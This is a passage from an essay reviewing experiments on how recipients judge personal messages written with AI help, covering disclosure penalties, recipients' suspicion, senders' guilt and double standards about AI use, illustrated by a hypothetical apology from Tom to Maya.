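With the label, the apology's average fell from 0.75 to 0.50, and the blame message's rose from 0.39 to 0.50. The signalling argument predicts this result for the apology. But the average may hide disagreement, since half the readers could have seen warmth and the other half coldness. The change for the blame message was small enough to be due to chance.

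The second study had 280 participants and added messages in which John gave thanks or boasted. This time people rated John's warmth directly, from 1 to 7.

| John's message | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label lowered John's rating by about a point for the apology and slightly less for the thanks. His ratings for the boast and the blame rose a little, but neither rise was statistically significant. Khadpe and colleagues describe AI as making senders of unkind messages seem less cold. With about 35 people in each group, the safer conclusion is that the label didn't make those senders look noticeably worse. That still counts against the idea that people simply dislike anyone who uses AI. It also fits Hohenstein and Jung's lifeboat experiment, in which students put some of the blame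 for a failed chat on the AI.

Participants who saw the label also explained why they thought John had used AI, and their answers were fairly generous. Of 145 reasons, 73 were that he needed help finding the words, 30 that the subject was sensitive and 22 that he was short of time. Eleven were that he was lazy, and only nine that he didn't care about the recipient. Even so, these participants rated him less warm after an apology, and less competent across all four messages. Maya could therefore believe that Tom was sorry but bad at saying so, and still be less moved than if he had written the apology himself.

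### When nobody mentions AI

Labels are rare in real messages. Zhu and Molnar asked what happens without one, in two experiments with about 1,300 Americans.

In November 2024, 647 people each read an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you from a close friend, an application for a job as a nanny, a cover letter or feedback from a colleague. ChatGPT had written all four. One group read that Alex had generated the whole email with a chatbot and changed nothing, and another that Alex had written every word. A third group read that either was possible, and a fourth read nothing about AI. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, friendliness and intelligence. In the table, zero is about the average rating across the experiment.

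| What participants knew | Average rating of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote the email | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Either was possible | 0.13 |
| AI wrote the email | −0.94 |

Participants rated Alex far more highly when they knew that Alex had written the message than when they knew that AI had (d = 1.69). One participant wrote, "I would find Alex to be lazy and insincere." But people who heard nothing about AI rated Alex just as highly as those who believed that Alex had written every word.

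Seven months later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 654 new participants and different messages, including texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports the same pattern. This time participants also estimated how much time and thought had gone into the message and how well it reflected the sender's feelings. All three estimates were lower when people knew AI had written it. People who were told nothing about who wrote the message assumed as much thought had gone into it as those who believed a person had written it.

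In the researchers' analysis, the lower estimates of mental effort and of how well the message reflected the sender's feelings fully accounted for the penalty. This supports the signalling argument, though less firmly than the main result does, because the researchers assigned authorship at random but participants made the effort estimates themselves. Someone annoyed to learn about the AI might have rated Alex lower on everything, including effort.

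### How naive recipients are

Zhu and Molnar used their first experiment to estimate how suspicious people were when they knew that AI was possible. They assumed that such a person's rating would be a weighted average of the ratings for a human and an AI author. If p is the probability that AI wrote the email, then

rating = (1 − p) × 0.39 + p × (−0.94)

The group that knew either was possible gave Alex 0.13, which corresponds to a p of about 19 percent. For the friend's thank-you email alone, p was 18 percent.

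Zhu and Molnar call these impressions overly positive, because 46 percent of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But this figure counts people, not messages. Someone who used AI to edit one of the 100 messages they sent in that time is part of the 46 percent, even though they wrote the other 99 on their own. The figure also includes light editing, while the participants were considering whether AI had written the whole email. For an ordinary message in 2024, 19 percent may even have been too high.

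The group that received no information gives a better reason to call recipients naive, because its ratings showed no sign of suspicion. People also seemed to underestimate AI use among those close to them, perhaps because they preferred to think well of people they knew. On average, they guessed that 34 percent of their friends, relatives and close colleagues had ever used AI to write or edit a message, compared with 42 percent of Americans in general.

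Using AI didn't make people more suspicious of others. In Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*, Molnar says that people who used AI at least every other day judged senders slightly less harshly when they knew AI had written the message. When nobody mentioned AI, they trusted the sender as much as everyone else did.

### Why users stay silent, and who pays if suspicion grows

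These results give Tom a strong reason not to mention the chatbot, since admitting he used it would bring the penalty, and Maya will probably credit him with the apology otherwise. Molnar made the same point to Dolan, saying that heavy users can come across as more articulate without any loss "unless they admit that they used AI."

The formula also shows what could happen if recipients became more suspicious. The first row is the measured rating for a known human author, and the other rows are calculated.

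| Chance that AI wrote it, in the recipient's view | Rating of a sender who says nothing | Gain over admitting to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.39 | 1.33 |
| 20% | 0.12 | 1.06 |
| 50% | −0.28 | 0.67 |
| 80% | −0.67 | 0.27 |

At every level of suspicion in the table, users get a better reception if they stay silent, so no individual gains by being the first to confess. But the middle column also applies to people who write their own messages. At 50 percent suspicion, someone who spent an evening on an apology gets the same lukewarm reception as someone who spent a minute on it. Wojtowicz and DeDeo predicted this loss, but Zhu and Molnar's experiments suggest that it hadn't yet happened for ordinary messages by mid-2025.

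Telling someone that you wrote a message without AI might backfire. Participants who knew that Alex had written every word rated Alex no higher than participants who had been told nothing did, and merely raising the possibility of AI lowered the rating to 0.13. If Tom added "I wrote this without ChatGPT", Maya couldn't check, and she might start to wonder whether he had used it for earlier messages.

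People's suspicion may not grow as smoothly as in the formula. Zhu and Molnar point out that falsely accusing a friend could do more harm than being fooled by one, so people may give a sender the benefit of the doubt until the evidence is strong. After one bad experience, they might stop doing so. The woman whose boyfriend pasted in the chatbot's introduction probably raised her estimate by more than a few percentage points.

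If writing loses its value as evidence, people can rely on other evidence. Molnar says some employers already give less weight to cover letters and more to personal recommendations. He suggests that anyone who wants to seem heartfelt should phone, leave a voicemail or speak in person.

### Guilt and greeting cards

Senders may have reason to avoid AI even if nobody would find out, because using it could make them feel guilty. *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine’s Day could be disastrous* (Givi, Kirk and Hass, 2026) describes five experiments in which hundreds of people imagined writing emotional messages to loved ones, such as birthday cards, love letters and emails of appreciation. In each, people felt guiltier when they imagined using AI than when they imagined writing the message themselves.

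The most useful comparisons are with other messages that senders didn't write themselves. People felt no guilt about buying a card with a printed message, but when they imagined a friend secretly writing the message for them, they felt as guilty as they did about using AI.

A printed card, a friend's draft and a chatbot's draft all spare the sender the work of finding words. The card didn't make people feel guilty as the drafts did, which suggests that the guilt isn't mainly about saving effort. The card differs because the recipient knows the sender didn't write the verse. Givi and colleagues use the term "source-credit discrepancy" for the gap between who wrote the words and who appears to have written them. The results match the earlier argument about Cyrano and greeting cards.

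People also felt less guilty if they never delivered the message. An undelivered AI-written love letter takes as little effort as a delivered one, but it misleads nobody. Guilt was weaker when the recipient was an acquaintance instead of a close friend, which may be because an acquaintance expects less effort, so the sender has less to be dishonest about. The greeting card is an imperfect comparison because it is also a familiar custom, and people rarely feel guilty about doing what everybody does.

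Recipients may distinguish more sharply between human and machine help than senders do. In *The illusion of empathy*, Dorigoni and Giardino had people evaluate messages for emotional occasions, such as a terminal illness, that supposedly came from a close friend, a florist, Google or ChatGPT. Ratings of authenticity and moral respect fell most when people believed the source was ChatGPT. But participants judged the source of the words, not a friend who had passed them off as his own, so the study doesn't show whether Maya would forgive a human ghostwriter more easily.

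If Tom feels guilty because he is being dishonest, telling Maya about the chatbot should relieve the guilt, but it would also trigger the disclosure penalty. Givi and colleagues recommend using AI to brainstorm, then editing the draft and adding details that only the sender would know. This makes the message more the sender's own and probably makes him feel better. The recipient may still disapprove, since Claessens and colleagues' participants thought less of people who had used AI but finished the work themselves.

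The experiments measured how guilty people felt about something they had only imagined doing. Tom might feel bad when a researcher asks him to imagine deceiving Maya, but feel only relief once she has forgiven him. Guilt evidently doesn't stop everyone, since people left confessions in the box in the park.

### One's own use and other people's

People may also excuse themselves more readily than they excuse others, though the evidence depends on how researchers ask. In *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations* (2023), Purcell, Dong and colleagues showed 477 people in Britain examples of AI tools that alter text, voices or video. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated open use more acceptable (3.41) than secret use (2.72). They thought other people were more likely to use the tools (3.73) than they were themselves (2.80).

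Everyone in that study answered questions about open and secret use one after the other, which may have drawn attention to the difference. In the second study, 765 Americans each rated only one kind of use by one kind of user, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Question | Average answers |
|---|---|
| How acceptable is it? | Open use 57, secret use 54 |
| How acceptable is it? | Others' use 58, own use 53 |
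| How likely is it? | Others' use 71, own use 40 |

The difference between open and secret use almost vanished and was no longer statistically significant. People care about secrecy when someone points it out but may not think of it otherwise. Similarly, Zhu and Molnar's participants became warier only after reading that AI use was possible.

Participants were slightly stricter about their own use than about other people's, the reverse of the usual double standard. The difference was larger when they predicted behavior. When they rated a tool ten points more acceptable, their estimate of how likely they were to use it rose by about 7.8 points, while their estimate for other people rose by only 3.4. Purcell and colleagues conclude that people expect themselves to act on their principles and others to use AI irresponsibly.

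A weaker conclusion would also explain the numbers. Tom knows his own principles, so he can predict that he won't use a tool he disapproves of. He doesn't know what "others" think, and the word could have meant friends, colleagues or strangers. He should therefore expect a weaker link between his principles and their behaviour than between his principles and his own, even if they are all as principled as he is.

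Purcell and colleagues also say that people overestimate how much others use AI, while Zhu and Molnar found the opposite. Timing may explain part of the difference. Purcell and colleagues' data come from 2021 and 2022, before many current tools became common (Setionago, 2026, *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*). Their participants were mostly predicting the use of unfamiliar technology, including software that changes facial expressions during video calls. By late 2024, Zhu and Molnar could compare people's guesses with what participants said they had done.

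Workplace studies have found the more familiar double standard, in which people go easier on themselves than on others. Coman and Cardon asked more than 1,000 American professionals to judge a congratulatory email supposedly written with low, medium or high AI help. Some participants imagined that they had written it, and others that their supervisor had. Euronews (2025) reports that participants were lenient about their own AI use and more sceptical when a supervisor had used the same amount.

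One reason may be that people give themselves too much credit. In Workplace Insight's *People think GenAI is perfectly fine in their own work*, the researcher Tuk describes experiments with more than 5,000 participants on tasks such as job applications and student assignments. People who worked with AI tended to overestimate their own contribution because they believed they had used it only for inspiration.

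This could explain why Purcell and colleagues' participants weren't lenient with themselves. They were rating tools that most of them had probably never used, so they had no contribution of their own to exaggerate. If the same tendency applies to personal messages, Tom could change three words in an apology drafted for him and honestly remember it as his own. His guilt would then fade, but Maya would react much the same way if she found out how he had written it.

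### Identical words and imaginary friends

Researchers keep the wording identical and vary only who participants believe wrote it. This design also removes the main reason for using AI, to send something better than the sender could write alone. ChatGPT wrote all the messages in Khadpe and colleagues' studies and in Zhu and Molnar's first experiment, including those that participants thought a person had written. The disclosure penalty is therefore the difference between how people judge an AI draft and how they judge an equally polished message they believe the sender wrote unaided.

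Tom's choice is different, because everything he writes himself sounds defensive. In Khadpe and colleagues' second study, John was rated 4.75 for warmth after an apology labelled as AI-assisted and 4.08 after an unaided message of blame. If Tom's own message would seem to blame Maya, he might do better to send the AI draft and admit that he used AI. The comparison is rough, because the two messages belonged to different versions of the story, but it shows how someone could lose some warmth by disclosing AI use and still seem warmer than if they had written the message themselves.

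The friends in these experiments are also imaginary. A participant knows Alex only from a short background story and one email, so learning that AI wrote the email removes most of the evidence about Alex. Maya has known Tom for years, so a message that reveals little should not change her opinion of him much, and the penalty could be smaller.

The negative reaction could also be stronger in real life than in these experiments. In *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, Collins mentions a newlywed who wrote on Reddit that she felt deeply hurt when she discovered that her partner had used ChatGPT for his wedding vows. She was reacting to her own spouse, whereas participants imagine a friend called John. She also found out by herself, while participants usually learn about the AI from a label or from the researchers. An experiment that reveals AI use in this neutral way may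 underestimate how people react to discovering a secret.

Most of the experiments tested whole drafts, and none described here tested a completed word. Khadpe and colleagues' label mentioned only "parts" of the message, but even that suggests more help than a keyboard gives by offering "worries" after "No". Readers may also have wondered why anyone would add the label unless AI had done a great deal. The results are most relevant to Tom's apology, less so to a suggested reply and hardly at all to word completion.

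Almost all the participants were British or American, and many came from websites that pay people to take surveys. A machine-drafted message might do the sender less harm in places where people normally use set phrases for condolences or thanks. *A Costly Co-Pilot?* reports large effects on judgements of moral character in four studies across three countries, with 1,219 people in total. These studies compared people who completed a task with and without AI, so they add more to the evidence on AI users than to the evidence on personal messages.

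Attitudes may also change with familiarity. In Purcell and colleagues' data, people who were more familiar with such tools found them more acceptable, and Zhu and Molnar found a slightly smaller penalty among heavy users. Neither result shows that familiarity causes acceptance, because people who dislike AI have less reason to become familiar with it. Recipients were no more suspicious in Zhu and Molnar's second experiment than in their first, seven months earlier, although AI use had grown in between. But the second experiment took place in mid-2025, well before phones and email programs began offering replies in the user's own style. Molnar is now testing whether high stakes or a bad personal experience makes people suspect AI.
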